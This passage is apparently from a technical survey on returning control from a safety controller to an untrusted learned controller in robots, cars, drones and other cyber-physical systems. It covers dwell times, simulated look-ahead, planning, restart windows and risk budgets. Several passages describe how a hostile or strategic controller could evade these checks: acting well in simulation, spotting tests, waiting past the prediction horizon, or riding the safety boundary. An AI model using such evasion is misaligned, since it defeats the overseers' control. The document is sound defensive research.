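A step is 3.2 milliseconds, so even the longest of these waits was short. The longer waits also had a benefit, because the network retrained while the safety controller was in charge. After retraining, it was still vulnerable to some of the same attacks with *m* = 2, but not to any of them with *m* = 3 or 4. So where a system retrains during the override, the designer should also consider the retraining when choosing the margin.

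### Waiting times

A dwell time is simpler than any of these conditions, since the decision module needs only a clock. But it can safely apply only to the safety controller, because requiring the complex controller to stay in charge for a minimum time would prevent the decision module from overriding it when necessary. Perhaps for this reason, *Scalable Safety-Preserving Robust Control Synthesis for Continuous-Time Linear Systems* (2013) rejects dwell times as incompatible with its safety guarantee, and proposes mixing some of the safe command into the high-performance one. However, Jäger and colleagues warn that two conflicting commands can cancel out when mixed, for example if one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right.

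Keeping the safety controller in charge for a minimum time avoids this problem. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, an earlier design from the group that developed the ellipse, returns control only if the complex controller's next command is safe and a time *T*<sub>d</sub> has passed since the override. To choose *T*<sub>d</sub>, the researchers simulated the safety controller from 11,907 starting states on 100 random paths each. They measured how long the robot took to settle within 0.1 m of the path and set *T*<sub>d</sub> to the longest relevant time, 12.45 s.

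On a 70 m track with sharp corners, the combined system was barely faster than the safety controller. It averaged 0.492 m/s, compared with 0.490 m/s for the safety controller and 0.730 m/s for the trained network on its own. Some of the network's extra speed was unsafe, because the network alone had strayed up to 1.375 m from the path. But the 12.45 s waiting time clearly contributed to the slowdown. At 0.5 m/s the robot covers about 6 m in that time, which is most of the 7.5 m or 10 m between corners. On a gently curving track, the network apparently needed no overrides, and the combined system was as fast as the network alone.

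The 12.45 s was not a true worst case either. The same simulations predicted that the robot would stray at most 0.681 m under the safety controller, but on the track, with a deliberately undertrained network, it strayed 0.936 m because the turns were sharper than in the simulated paths. The later design with the ellipse recovered in 2.3 to 2.8 s on average in an idealised simulation, and never took more than 4.45 s. The two designs used different robots and safety controllers, so the return condition doesn't explain the whole difference. Still, a fixed time makes every override as long as the slowest one, which a condition on the state avoids.

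*An Extended Convergence Result for Behaviour Tree Controllers* (2023) combines the two approaches. Its robot switches from a data-driven controller to one that reduces risk, and switches back only after the risk has been acceptable for *T* seconds without interruption. A short *T* is enough to filter out sensor noise. The paper proves that this delay preserves its guarantee that the robot eventually reaches its goal.

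Control theory also provides a formula for the minimum dwell time, although it rests on an assumption that an untrusted controller doesn't meet. Nakamura, Ito and Ishii (2026), in *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts*, consider controllers that all bring the plant back towards its target, so that after *t* steps the deviation satisfies

‖*x*<sub>*t*</sub>‖ ≤ *κρ*<sup>*t*</sup>‖*x*<sub>0</sub>‖ + *βW*

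Here *κ* ≥ 1 allows the deviation to grow at first, *ρ* < 1 is the factor by which it then shrinks at each step, and *βW* covers outside disturbances. Switching too often can make the plant unstable even though each controller is stable, because every switch may bring a new burst of growth. A stay of *τ* steps multiplies the old deviation by at most *κρ*<sup>*τ*</sup>, which is less than 1 if

*τ* > log *κ* / log(1/*ρ*)

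For example, if *κ* = 4 and *ρ* = 0.9, each controller has to stay in charge for at least 14 steps. A longer time is better, because the guaranteed limit on the deviation includes a term of about 48*βW* with 14 steps but only about 6*βW* with 28.

Nakamura and colleagues can assume that every controller is stable because they know the plant and exclude unstable ones. Nobody has verified *κ* and *ρ* for an untrusted controller. Engineers can still use the formula to estimate how long the safety controller needs to undo a given deviation, but the formula doesn't guarantee that alternating between the two controllers is stable.

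*Towards Safe Path Tracking* also discusses average dwell time, which allows some quick switches as long as switches are rare enough on average. In the standard definition, the number of switches in any period of length *T* may not exceed *N*<sub>0</sub> + *T*/*τ*, where *τ* is the average dwell time and *N*<sub>0</sub> allows for short bursts. With *τ* = 12.45 s and *N*<sub>0</sub> = 2, there could be at most six switches in a minute, and some could follow each other immediately. The network could then take over again soon after a minor override. The researchers left this approach for future work, noting that it would require stricter monitoring of the return.

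### Whether the return condition affects safety

Phan and colleagues regard a badly timed return as wasteful but not dangerous. Damare and colleagues take the same view, so they design their return condition by rule of thumb. The safety controller keeps the plant in the recoverable region, and the decision module blocks any command from the complex controller that would take the plant out of it. By induction, a plant that starts in a recoverable state always remains in one, however often control switches between the two controllers.

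The argument is sound, but it has three premises.

**The decision module checks every command, including the first one after a return.** In both papers' switching logic, however, the module tests the override condition only if the complex controller was already in charge at the previous step, so when control returns it tests only the return condition. Phan and colleagues therefore require that control return only in states where no command could trigger an override. Damare and colleagues' rule doesn't guarantee this.

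The rover could crash under this rule. One step after the override at 5.5 m/s, it is travelling at 5 m/s and is 2.95 m from the obstacle, 0.45 m more than it needs to stop. Full braking keeps this spare distance constant, so *ḣ* is zero if the module measures it while the safety controller is braking, and the inequality holds for any *m*. With *m* = 2 and a top speed of 10 m/s, the rover also satisfies the rule's other half, on distance from the obstacle. The complex controller therefore regains control and accelerates for one step. The rover now needs 3.025 m to stop but has only 2.425 m, so it will hit the obstacle at about 2.4 m/s even under full braking.

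Damare and colleagues observed no such failure in their microgrid. To prevent it, the module only has to apply the override condition to the first command as well.

**The model of the plant is correct.** Jäger and colleagues' robot shows how much depends on this assumption. In an idealised simulation, predicting the effect of a command one step ahead was enough to keep the robot within 1 m of its path in all 4,000 runs. On the real robot, the same check let it stray between 5 and 11 m. Predicting 10 steps ahead mostly solved the problem, but the robot still exceeded the limit in 3 of 43 overrides when it could switch between two safety controllers. Only predicting 15 steps ahead kept it within the limit in every configuration.

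If an override can fail, the return condition affects safety, because each return creates an opportunity for another override. A return condition that halves the number of overrides therefore also makes the system safer. At a failure rate of 3 in 43, the chance of at least one failure in ten independent overrides would be about 50%. This figure is only an illustration, because the sample is small and the researchers caused the faults on purpose.

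The list of unsafe states must be complete, because the decision module protects only against the dangers its designers have specified. Desai and colleagues, for instance, protect their drone separately against collisions and against running out of battery. If they had left out the battery, a drone could have switched back and forth between controllers until it ran out of power and fell, and the module would have counted it as safe until then. Designers can easily overlook wear in the same way. If chattering wore down the first rover's brakes, the model of the plant would also become incorrect.

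Even if all three premises hold, a hostile controller can still waste time by provoking an override whenever it gets control. If the dwell time is 12.45 s and the hostile controller has control for 0.1 s between overrides, the safety controller would be in charge 99% of the time. This is a nuisance, but the system would be hardly slower than if it never returned control.

Wear is a more serious problem, because a permanent override would avoid it. Without hysteresis, a controller that acts every 0.1 s could cause up to ten switches a second. A dwell time of 12.45 s limits it to fewer than five returns a minute.

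A hostile controller can also stay close to the boundary without crossing it. For example, it might always leave the rover just enough room to stop. A disturbance missing from the model, such as an unexpected slope, could then cause a collision. A stricter return condition doesn't prevent this, because the controller can go back to the boundary once it has control. The designer would have to make the override condition stricter too, which also restricts a well-behaved controller.

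### Limiting the number of returns

Safety margins and waiting times limit how often control switches, but not the total number of switches. Even at fewer than five returns a minute, a controller could cause more than 200 overrides in an hour. A designer can cap the number of returns, for example at three per mission, after which the safety controller keeps control until a person has investigated. If each override had the 3-in-43 chance of failure, a cap that allowed five overrides would keep the total risk to about 30%. Without a cap, the risk would approach 100% as overrides accumulated.

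A less drastic option is to lengthen the wait after each override. If the first wait is 1 s and each later wait is twice as long as the one before, the waits after ten overrides add up to about 17 minutes. Doubling the wait barely affects a controller that fails once, but soon leaves one that fails constantly with very little control. The designer also needs a rule for shortening the wait again after a period without overrides, or a long mission will end with the safety controller permanently in charge.

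Any such limit works better if it excludes overrides caused by a gust of wind or a conservative estimate of the recoverable region, since these are no evidence against the controller. An attacker who can trigger a few overrides, for instance with altered inputs like those Damare and colleagues generated, could also use up the allowance and shut out a healthy controller for the rest of the mission. This may be acceptable for a rover that can wait for a technician, but an aircraft whose safety controller can only circle until the fuel runs out needs some way for the untrusted controller to earn more returns.

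## Predicting whether control will have to be taken away again

A safety margin has to allow for the worst commands the complex controller could give. For the rover travelling at 5 m/s with an obstacle 4 m away, a margin of five such steps means waiting until the rover has stopped. If the complex controller was about to brake or turn away, the wait was unnecessary. The decision module can avoid unnecessary waits by predicting what the complex controller would do next and returning control only if it predicts no new override.

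### Simulating the next few steps

Phan and colleagues propose the simplest rule of this kind. While the safety controller is in control, the decision module runs the network on a model of the plant, starting from the current state. At each simulated step, the network outputs a command and the module tests it against the override condition. If a command fails, the safety controller keeps control and the module tries again one step later. If *T* simulated steps pass without a failure, control returns to the network.

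Let *O*(*s*, *a*) mean that command *a* meets the override condition in state *s*, and let *π*(*s*) be the network's command. Control returns in state *s*<sub>*t*</sub> if

*O*(*s*′<sub>*k*</sub>, *π*(*s*′<sub>*k*</sub>)) is false for every *k* from *t* to *t* + *T*

where the simulation starts at *s*′<sub>*t*</sub> = *s*<sub>*t*</sub> and continues with *s*′<sub>*k*+1</sub> = *f*(*s*′<sub>*k*</sub>, *π*(*s*′<sub>*k*</sub>)). The test includes the network's first command, which the microgrid rule of Damare and colleagues left unchecked.

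Suppose the rover's network would hold its speed at 5 m/s. The rover would travel 0.5 m per step and needs 2.5 m to stop, so the network's fourth command would cause an override. A ten-step simulation predicts this override, so the safety controller stays in charge. If the network would instead brake at 3.5 m/s², the rover would stop after 3.6 m without an override, and control can return at once.

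The simulation misses anything beyond its horizon. With the obstacle 10 m away, a network that keeps the speed constant would pass the ten-step test, then cause an override at its sixteenth command, 1.5 s after regaining control. Phan and colleagues used *T* = 10 for both their pendulum and their artificial pancreas, and found that the exact value mattered little.

Looking further ahead mattered more in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, which predicts whether a simulated car will crash and whether it can still reach its checkpoints within its budget. With one-step predictions, the car completed 52% of its missions and needed the fallback controller about 17 times per run. With four-step predictions, it completed 72% and needed the fallback about five times. Predicting six or eight steps ahead added almost nothing. In every mission that still failed, the fallback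 had taken over but could not rescue it.

The pendulum results suggest that a look-ahead rule, unlike the rover's distance rule, can also test whether retraining has fixed the untrusted controller. Phan and colleagues started with an undertrained network that, on its own, met the override condition in 976 of 1,000 runs. With the safety controller and retraining added, only 28 of 2,000 runs had an override, and in those the safety controller was in charge for about 160 steps on average. One likely reason it took so long to return control is that the simulation kept predicting another override until retraining had corrected the network.

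### Planning the return over a longer stretch of road

Dynamic Simplex, the design by Luo and colleagues, looks ahead over the next three stretches of road and predicts weather, traffic and sensor faults. The decision module plans ahead only when deciding whether to return control. For an override, it picks the controller with the better immediate reward.

The planning uses a semi-Markov decision process, a standard model for decisions that arise at irregular intervals. Here a decision arises when the car enters a new stretch of road, the weather or traffic changes, a sensor fails, or a monitor's alarm changes. The state records the car's speed, these conditions, which controller is in charge and how often control has already switched. The module can either keep the current controller or switch. The reward for a return is

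*R* = *α*<sub>1</sub>*p* − *α*<sub>2</sub>*c* − *α*<sub>3</sub>*w*

where *p* is the expected speed, *c* the likelihood of a collision and *w* a penalty for earlier switches. The penalty is zero after at most one switch. After *n* switches it is *n*/*m*, where *m* is the largest number that could occur within the planning horizon. Luo and colleagues set the three weights to 1, 1 and 0.5. They leave the penalty out when deciding on an override, since it might otherwise keep a dangerous controller in charge.

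Suppose the complex controller scores 0.8 for speed and 0.1 for collision risk, and the safety controller scores 0.5 and 0.02. Subtracting risk from speed gives the complex controller the higher total, 0.70 against 0.48. After three of a possible five switches, the penalty lowers its total from 0.70 to 0.40, so the safety controller should stay in charge on this step.

Returning control also affects what happens later, so the module estimates total rewards with Monte Carlo tree search. For each decision, it simulates 500 possible futures, sampling the next event each time and concentrating on choices that have turned out well so far. The simulations use a surrogate instead of the controllers themselves. This neural network, trained on 164 hours of simulated driving, estimates how fast each controller would drive and how likely it would be to crash.

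Road rules then allow control to return on main roads, overpasses and freeways, but not at intersections, in roundabouts or during lane changes. The complex controller has been idle, so before taking over it runs in shadow mode until it has caught up with the car's situation.

### Results in a driving simulator

Luo and colleagues ran each of five configurations 30 times on each of four tracks in CARLA, a driving simulator:

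- a neural controller that drives mainly by camera
- an autopilot, which serves as the safety controller
- one-way switching, which never returns control
- greedy switching, which returns control when the immediate reward favours it
- Dynamic Simplex

Nobody had verified the autopilot or the override, so returning control at the wrong time could end in a crash. The table compares greedy switching with Dynamic Simplex on three tracks and lists the greedy figure first.

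| Camera fault | Track | Median time (s) | Failed runs | Returns per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Downtown | 129 / 152 | 2 / 1 | 4.5 / 2.4 |
| None | Suburb | 108 / 111 | 0 / 0 | 1.5 / 0.7 |
| None | Freeway | 427 / 362 | 1 / 0 | 4.7 / 3.0 |
| Permanent | Downtown | 161 / 158 | 10 / 0 | 4.6 / 3.8 |
| Permanent | Suburb | 115 / 118 | 15 / 6 | 1.4 / 2.2 |
| Permanent | Freeway | 433 / 492 | 8 / 0 | 5.5 / 4.2 |
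| Intermittent | Downtown | 109 / 160 | 2 / 0 | 4.1 / 4.5 |
| Intermittent | Suburb | 111 / 113 | 11 / 3 | 1.5 / 1.8 |
| Intermittent | Freeway | 394 / 471 | 8 / 0 | 4.0 / 4.2 |

On the fourth track, a tunnel leading into a city, neither design failed a run. The paper reports the same times for all three conditions, 116.5 s for greedy switching and 106 s for Dynamic Simplex. At least some of these times are probably wrong, since random faults should have changed them.

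Without a fault, planning made little difference to safety. Half of the infraction score is based on the share of the route completed, and a quarter each on avoiding vehicles and avoiding other objects. A perfect score is 1, and both designs had a median of 1 on every track. Dynamic Simplex switched less often and was faster on the freeway and tunnel tracks, but slower on the other two.

Planning helped much more when the camera failed. Across all four tracks, a permanent fault caused 33 failed runs out of 120 with greedy switching and 6 with Dynamic Simplex. An intermittent fault caused 21 failed runs with greedy switching and 3 with Dynamic Simplex. Dynamic Simplex's median score stayed at 1 throughout, while greedy switching's fell to between 0.7 and 0.86 on three tracks with the permanent fault. Greedy switching was often faster, but the medians apparently leave out failed runs, which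 makes it look better than it was.

With the intermittent fault, Dynamic Simplex returned control more often than greedy switching on all four tracks, so the improvement did not come simply from switching less. Its switches were presumably better timed.

The suburban track gives the clearest evidence both for returning control and against relying on planning alone. A planner can't make up for a safety controller that is less reliable than the controller it replaces. The autopilot failed all 30 runs on this track in every condition, and so did one-way switching, which left the autopilot in charge. But with the permanent fault, Dynamic Simplex failed 6 runs, while the neural controller alone failed 5. With the intermittent fault, Dynamic Simplex failed 3 runs and the neural controller failed none.

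Faults also reduced the benefit of returning control. Compared with one-way switching, Dynamic Simplex saved 99 s downtown and 203 s on the freeway when the camera worked, but only 5 s and 22 s when it failed permanently.

The road rules mattered mainly on the freeway, where Dynamic Simplex failed 4 of 30 fault-free runs without them and none with them. Luo and colleagues suspect that switching controllers abruptly is destabilising at the high speeds there. Removing the penalty for earlier switches gave the fastest driving but a worse infraction score.

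With 500 simulated futures, each decision took 0.94 s on a 16-core desktop computer. With 100, it took 0.38 s, but the average infraction score fell to 0.95. With 2,000, it took 3 s and the average number of switches fell from 5.4 to 3.3, but trips took longer. A car moving at 10 m/s covers more than 9 m in 0.94 s, so the state may have changed by the time the module reaches a decision. If a new event occurs during planning, the module starts again. The delivery robot of Jäger and colleagues, using regions computed in advance, decides in 0.028 milliseconds on average.

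### Using the controller's actual behaviour

Recent work on robot arms evaluates the controller partly by what it does or proposes in the real situation. *AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) uses shadow mode, in which the learned policy keeps proposing short sequences of movements while a human operator corrects a two-armed robot. The system compares these proposals with the movements made at similar-looking moments in successful demonstrations, and it returns control to the policy after two acceptable comparisons in a row.

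In ten trials, Tang and Zhi moved a box by 5 cm so that the robot failed to grasp its lid. Their system was correct every time it returned control to the policy. An older monitor, which measured how unfamiliar the scene looked and used the same threshold for taking control away and returning it, was correct in at most 12% of its returns. When Tang and Zhi's system compared only images and ignored the proposed movements, its share of correct returns fell to 56%. In this small test, a familiar scene was therefore weak evidence that the policy would act correctly.

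*If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026) uses a predicted probability of failure. When the probability gets too high, the arm retraces its recent movements. In one version, the policy resumes once the probability drops below a second, lower threshold. The system then ignores the trigger for some steps. This prevents chattering, but it gives the complex controller a dwell time, a minimum period in control, which a Simplex decision module cannot safely allow.

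*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tests a policy by letting it work unassisted for short periods at intervals. Its scheduler, which also uses a semi-Markov decision process, divides a robot arm's time between the policy, which is still learning, and two kinds of automated help. The policy passes a trial if it makes enough progress along a demonstrated path without straying too far from it, and several passes in a row lengthen the next trial.

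On a ring-moving task, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% as its own success rate rose from zero to 88%. A scheduler with fixed probabilities but the same trials reached 75%. Lin and colleagues did not test their scheduler without the trials, so it is unclear how much the trials contributed. The method also requires mistakes to be tolerable. A person could stop the arm, but a similar trial on a freeway would be reasonable only with a reliable override.

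### When the simulated controller differs from the real one

Both the *T*-step rule and Dynamic Simplex rely on the controller behaving the same way once in control as it did in the forecast. Phan and colleagues come close to guaranteeing this because retraining stops when control returns, so the controller runs with the same weights they simulated. They also assume that the controller observes the plant's full state and that the plant model is known. If the network chooses partly at random, one simulation is not enough. A network with a 10% chance of causing an override within the horizon passes a single simulation 90% of the time, but passes 22 in a row only about 10% of the time.

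Retraining the controller is a bigger problem for a surrogate. Luo and colleagues' surrogate summarises how the controller drove in the past, so after retraining, the surrogate still describes the old controller, and someone would have to refit it to new drives. Tang and Zhi do the equivalent for their monitor, rebuilding its memory and recalculating its thresholds after every round of retraining.

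Overrides can also change the behaviour that a forecast is meant to predict. In *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026), the researchers copy the saved state of an AI agent that uses software tools, intervene once in the copy, let the original agent finish the task and score the result. A predictor learns from these scores when to intervene. After several interventions, however, the agent is in a situation that no score covers. The system therefore returns control to the agent for the rest of the task once the predictor proposes the same action three times in a row.

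Unfamiliar conditions cause errors even if the copy of the controller is exact. A controller that drives by camera needs simulated images, which can come from a world model, a neural network that generates what a robot would see after each action. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes such models as promising, partly because measurements taken during training often predict performance on a real robot poorly.

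World models are so far too optimistic in the cases that matter most here. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) ran the same robot policies in seven world models and in the environments those models were meant to imitate. It looked for small changes to a scene, such as moving an object, that sharply reduced a policy's success. On one set of two-armed tasks, 95.2% of the world models' predictions understated the change in success.

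*DreamTrue* (2026) found that ordinary world models overestimate how often weak policies succeed, because they generate successful grasps where the real ones failed. On its fitted line, a policy with a real success rate of 10% appears to succeed 18% of the time, while one with a real rate of 90% appears to succeed 91% of the time. Its improved model reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. A controller that has just been overridden is more likely than usual to be in a situation it handles badly, so this bias would favour returning control too early.

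A strategic controller might behave well in the simulation to regain control, but it would have to tell the simulation from reality. A small network without memory gives the same command for the same sensor readings, so it can behave differently in the simulation only if the readings differ. A more capable controller might notice artificial images or unusually simple traffic, and some AI models behave differently when they recognise a test. Even a perfect simulation covers only *T* steps, and a controller with a clock could wait until after those steps to misbehave.

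A predicted failure is still informative, because a controller trying to regain control has little reason to fail on purpose. A predicted success is much weaker evidence, so safety should not depend on it. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows how to avoid that dependence. Before accepting a command, its decision module checks the safety of a complete backup plan that starts with that command, such as pulling over and stopping. If the plan is unsafe, the module follows the last safe one. The controller regains control as soon as one of its commands passes, and the plant stays safe whatever the controller does later, as long as the plant model is right. This rule does not prevent chattering, so a forecast could still help avoid pointless returns of control.

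Other parts of the forecast don't depend on the controller's behavior. If the camera lens is broken, heavy rain is likely within a minute, or an intersection is coming up, there is reason for the decision module to wait even if it can't predict what the controller will do. Luo and colleagues estimate permanent sensor faults from past failures and temporary ones from weather and location, since rain is unlikely to block a camera in a tunnel. Traffic depends more on the controller, because other drivers react to the car.

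Luo and colleagues predicted weather, traffic and temporary camera faults with the same kinds of random process that generated them in the simulator, so their forecasts will probably be less accurate on real roads.

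## Limiting how long the controller holds control

A forecast of how the complex controller will behave can be wrong, and a hostile controller could make it wrong on purpose. Some designs therefore don't use forecasts. They assume that the controller will turn hostile the moment it regains control, calculate how soon it could do irreparable damage, and take control back before then. The safe window is the longest time the complex controller can hold control without any of its possible actions making the plant unrecoverable.

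Safe windows exist because physical plants have inertia. Suppose the first rover is standing still 20 m from the obstacle, and a hostile controller accelerates the rover towards it at 5 m/s². After 2 s, the rover has covered 10 m and reached 10 m/s. It needs the remaining 10 m to stop, so the brakes must come on within 2 s. If taking control back takes 0.4 s, the safe window is 1.6 s.

From a standstill, quadrupling the distance only doubles the time. The window is also shorter if the rover is already moving towards the obstacle. At 5 m/s, the same 20 m gives only 0.7 s.

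The safety margins for returning control used the same arithmetic, but the decision module still checked every command. A safe window needs no checks while it lasts, so it is useful when an intruder might have taken over the computer that does the checking, or when nobody knows what an attack would look like.

### Scheduling the next restart

Abdi and colleagues use safe windows to time restarts. After each restart, the safety controller runs the plant with the network off until the computer has set the timer for the next one.

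Let *δ* be the time until that restart and *T*<sub>r</sub> the time a reboot takes. The actuators go on carrying out the last command during the reboot, so a hostile controller in effect controls the plant for *δ* + *T*<sub>r</sub>. A value of *δ* is safe if it meets three conditions:

1. No possible commands could make the plant violate a safety constraint before the reboot is complete.
2. From any state the plant might be in by then, the safety controller can run it for a further time *T*<sub>α</sub> without violating a constraint.
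3. At the end of *T*<sub>α</sub>, the plant is in the recoverable region.

To write this formally, let Reach<sub>≤*t*</sub>(*x*, *C*) be all the states the plant could pass through within time *t*, starting from *x* under controller *C*, and let Reach<sub>=*t*</sub>(*x*, *C*) be the states it could be in at exactly time *t*. *S* is the set of admissible states, *R* the recoverable region, *UC* the untrusted controller and *SC* the safety controller. With *X* = Reach<sub>=*δ*+*T*r</sub>(*x*, *UC*) for the states possible at the end of the reboot, the conditions are:

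- Reach<sub>≤*δ*+*T*r</sub>(*x*, *UC*) ⊆ *S*
- Reach<sub>≤*T*α</sub>(*X*, *SC*) ⊆ *S*
- Reach<sub>=*T*α</sub>(*X*, *SC*) ⊆ *R*

For the rover, this means it must not hit the obstacle before the reboot ends or while braking afterwards, and it must end in a state from which the safety controller can keep it safe indefinitely.

Engineers usually have only a cautious estimate of *R*, in this case an ellipsoid, so a plant slightly outside the ellipsoid may still be easy to save. The extra time *T*<sub>α</sub> lets the computer check whether it is. This allows longer windows than the simpler rule of requiring the plant to be in *R* as soon as the reboot ends.

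A hostile controller's behavior can't be predicted, so the computer calculates the states the plant could reach under any command the actuators can carry out. It tries a value of *δ*, increases it if all three conditions hold, and reduces it if they don't. When the time allotted to the search runs out, the computer takes the largest safe value it has found and subtracts the time the search took. The untrusted controller regains control if any time remains. Otherwise, the computer stays isolated while the safety controller moves the plant further from danger, and the search starts again.

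### A warehouse and a helicopter

How useful a time limit is depends mainly on how quickly the plant can become unsafe. Abdi and colleagues compared a simulated warehouse, which had to stay between 20 and 30 °C, with a real two-fan helicopter on a laboratory stand, which had to avoid hitting the surface below it. The longest safe window was 6,235 s (about an hour and three quarters) for the warehouse and 1.23 s for the helicopter.

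Both windows depend on the state of the plant. The warehouse's window is shorter when it is very hot or cold outside, because the weather then helps the attacker. The helicopter's window is shorter when it is already descending. There is no window in states where the helicopter is still undamaged but its fans are too weak to stop the fall.

The researchers also calculated the complex controller's availability, meaning the share of time it is in charge:

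availability = *δ* / (*δ* + *T*<sub>s</sub> + *T*<sub>r</sub>)

where *T*<sub>s</sub> is the time spent in isolation. Averaged over many states, with more weight on common ones, they report 99.9% for the warehouse and 64.3% for the helicopter. (The warehouse figure seems slightly too high. They assumed a 10-second reboot, which would give 99.8% even with the longest window.)

The helicopter's computer took 0.39 s to reboot. Even with the longest window, the complex controller would be in charge for only 1.23 s of every 1.62 s, or 76% of the time. With a 0.1 s reboot, it could have control for 1.52 s of the same 1.62 s, or 94%. A quicker reboot therefore matters a great deal for fast plants. A well-behaved controller loses as much time as a hostile one because the design does not distinguish between them.

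A window of about a second also limits what the controller can do while it is in charge. The window may not even be long enough to connect to a remote server and log in.

Abdi and colleagues then tested four attacks. They did not try to break in, but started each attack from inside the control software:

- One attack shut down the helicopter's main control program at a random moment after isolation ended. The helicopter did not hit the surface.
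- Another replaced the sensor readings with false ones. The helicopter stayed safe but made less progress the earlier the attack began.
- In the worst case, the attacker switched off the fans as soon as isolation ended. The helicopter again stayed safe, but it spent most of its time rebooting or recovering and made no progress at all.
- In the warehouse, with the outside temperature at 45 °C, the attacker turned on both heaters. The computer restarted before the room passed 30 °C, and the safety controller then cooled it.

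The false sensor readings did no lasting harm because the computer had calculated the window from true readings, before the attacker could interfere. The attack on the fans shows that a persistent attacker can still make it useless to return control repeatedly to the helicopter's main program. Each return also relied on the timer and the calculation being right. Limiting the number of returns would be better in that situation.

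### An inner safe set

The search for *δ* has to run on the plant's own computer after every restart. *Design of Software Rejuvenation for CPS Security Using Invariant Sets* also reloads the software on a timer, but moves most of the calculation to the design stage.

The design uses two regions around a point where the plant is at rest, such as a hovering position. As in the delivery robot's return condition, *V*(*x*) = *x*ᵀ*Px* measures how far the plant is from that point. The safe set contains the states with *V*(*x*) ≤ 1, and the inner safe set contains those with *V*(*x*) ≤ *ε*, where *ε* is between 0 and 1. The complex controller gets control only when the plant is in the inner safe set.

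The safety controller reduces *V* at a rate of at least *γ*, so that

*V*(*x*(*t*)) ≤ *e*<sup>−*γt*</sup> *V*(*x*(0))

At worst, the plant starts at the edge of the safe set, where *V* = 1. It is certain to have reached the inner safe set once *e*<sup>−*γt*</sup> has fallen to *ε*, which takes

*T*<sub>SC</sub> = −ln(*ε*)/*γ*

For example, if *ε* = 0.01 and *γ* = 2 per second, the safety controller needs at most 2.3 s. Halving *ε* adds about 0.35 s. The researchers call the bound very conservative, so recovery should usually be quicker.

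The other calculation concerns what they call uncertain control, which includes both the complex controller's time in charge and the software refresh that follows. They assume that the plant starts anywhere in the inner safe set and receives the worst commands possible. The period of uncertain control, *T*<sub>UC</sub>, must end before the plant could leave the safe set. Subtracting the refresh time *T*<sub>SR</sub> gives the time for which the complex controller can hold control:

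*t*<sub>r</sub> = *T*<sub>UC</sub> − *T*<sub>SR</sub>

If the plant is still in the inner safe set after a refresh, the complex controller resumes at once. In Abdi and colleagues' design, by contrast, the safety controller runs after every restart.

If *T*<sub>UC</sub> is too short even for the refresh, engineers can shrink the inner safe set, which makes recovery take longer. They can also limit the commands the complex controller can give. Trusted hardware enforces these limits while the complex controller has control and during the refresh, then lifts them so the safety controller can use the actuators' full power.

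The researchers applied this to a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. It had to stay within 5 m of its hovering point vertically and 2 m horizontally, and tilt no more than 45°. They set *ε* to 0.01, which makes the inner safe set a tenth as wide as the safe set in every direction. The period of uncertain control was 0.37 s. The refresh took 0.1 s of that, leaving 0.27 s for the complex controller, or 73% of the time if the safety controller didn't have to step in.

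Even this short window required severe limits on the commands. The complex controller could apply at most 0.0033 newton-metres (Nm) of torque to roll or pitch the drone and 0.0005 Nm to turn it. The motors can produce 200 times as much, 0.66 and 0.1 Nm, according to *Software Rejuvenation for Secure Tracking Control*, which uses the same drone.

Without these limits, there would probably be no safe window. For a body that starts at rest, the time needed to turn through a given angle is inversely proportional to the square root of the torque. If that were the main constraint, full torque would cut the turning time from 0.37 s to about 0.03 s, which is less than the refresh takes. But the limits also apply to an honest controller, so it can't tilt the drone quickly to dodge something.

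In simulation, the drone stayed in the safe set when an attacker switched off all the propellers or tried to steer it to a different hovering point. After each refresh, the software only checked whether the drone was still in the inner safe set, so the protection did not depend on detecting either attack.

The tracking paper shows again how much the refresh time matters. With a larger inner safe set (*ε* = 0.05) and tighter position limits, the period of uncertain control was only 0.18 s. But the refresh took 0.03 s, so the complex controller could be in charge for the other 0.15 s, or 83% of the time.

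### Whether the attacker needs time to return

Other designs have shorter interruptions but depend on the attacker needing time to get back in. *A Timing-Based Framework for Designing Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems under Safety Constraint* (Al Maruf, Niu and colleagues, 2022) compares at least ten designs by how long the system can remain in each condition, such as corrupted, restarting or under the safety controller.

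One of these designs runs several copies of the control program, built differently so that an intrusion is likely to crash at least one of them. The crash triggers a repair from a backup copy. In the worst case, the system spends two control steps in the corrupted state and two on the repair, so it remains safe if the plant can tolerate four steps of disruption. Four steps take much less time than a full reboot usually does. However, the repair starts only if a copy crashes, and a neural network that has learned to drive dangerously may run without any software error.

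Another design restarts on a timer but has no safety controller, so the restored program must bring the plant back to a comfortable safety margin before the next intrusion. If attacks come too close together, the plant starts each one in a worse state than the last. Abdi and colleagues avoid this because their safety controller restores the margin while the network is off. Their guarantee therefore holds even if the complex controller issues harmful commands as soon as it takes control.

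This matters for a controller that is hostile because of its training, since it has no need to break in. Abdi and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the stored software contains nothing malicious. But their calculation allows for any commands from the untrusted controller, so it should still apply if a hostile network stays inactive during isolation and cannot alter the safety controller or the program that sets the timer. Someone would have to verify that separation.

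### A budget for the risk of failure

A safe window guarantees safety only if disturbances have a known limit. If a gust of wind could be arbitrarily strong, no window is completely safe. The Safe-visor architecture therefore limits the probability of failure over a whole run. A supervisor checks every action the untrusted controller proposes and accepts it only if the total risk stays within this limit. Otherwise, a "safety advisor" chooses the action that makes failure least likely.

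Zhong, Zamani and Caccamo (2019), in *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the simplest version. Let *ρ* be the budget, for example 1%. At step *k*, the supervisor accepts action *a* if

*S*<sub>*k*</sub> × (1 − *F*<sub>*k*</sub>(*a*)) ≥ 1 − *ρ*

*S*<sub>*k*</sub> represents the risks already taken. For every earlier step, the supervisor calculates the probability that the plant would stay safe, given its state and the action at the time, and multiplies these probabilities together. *F*<sub>*k*</sub>(*a*) is the probability of failure in the rest of the run if the plant carries out *a* now and the safety advisor makes all later decisions.

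Suppose the budget is 1% and *S*<sub>*k*</sub> is 0.996. An action with a future risk of 0.5% gives 0.996 × 0.995 = 0.991, so the supervisor accepts it. An action with a future risk of 0.7% gives 0.989, so the supervisor rejects it. Past risks count even if nothing went wrong, so a controller that takes risky actions early in the run has less freedom later.

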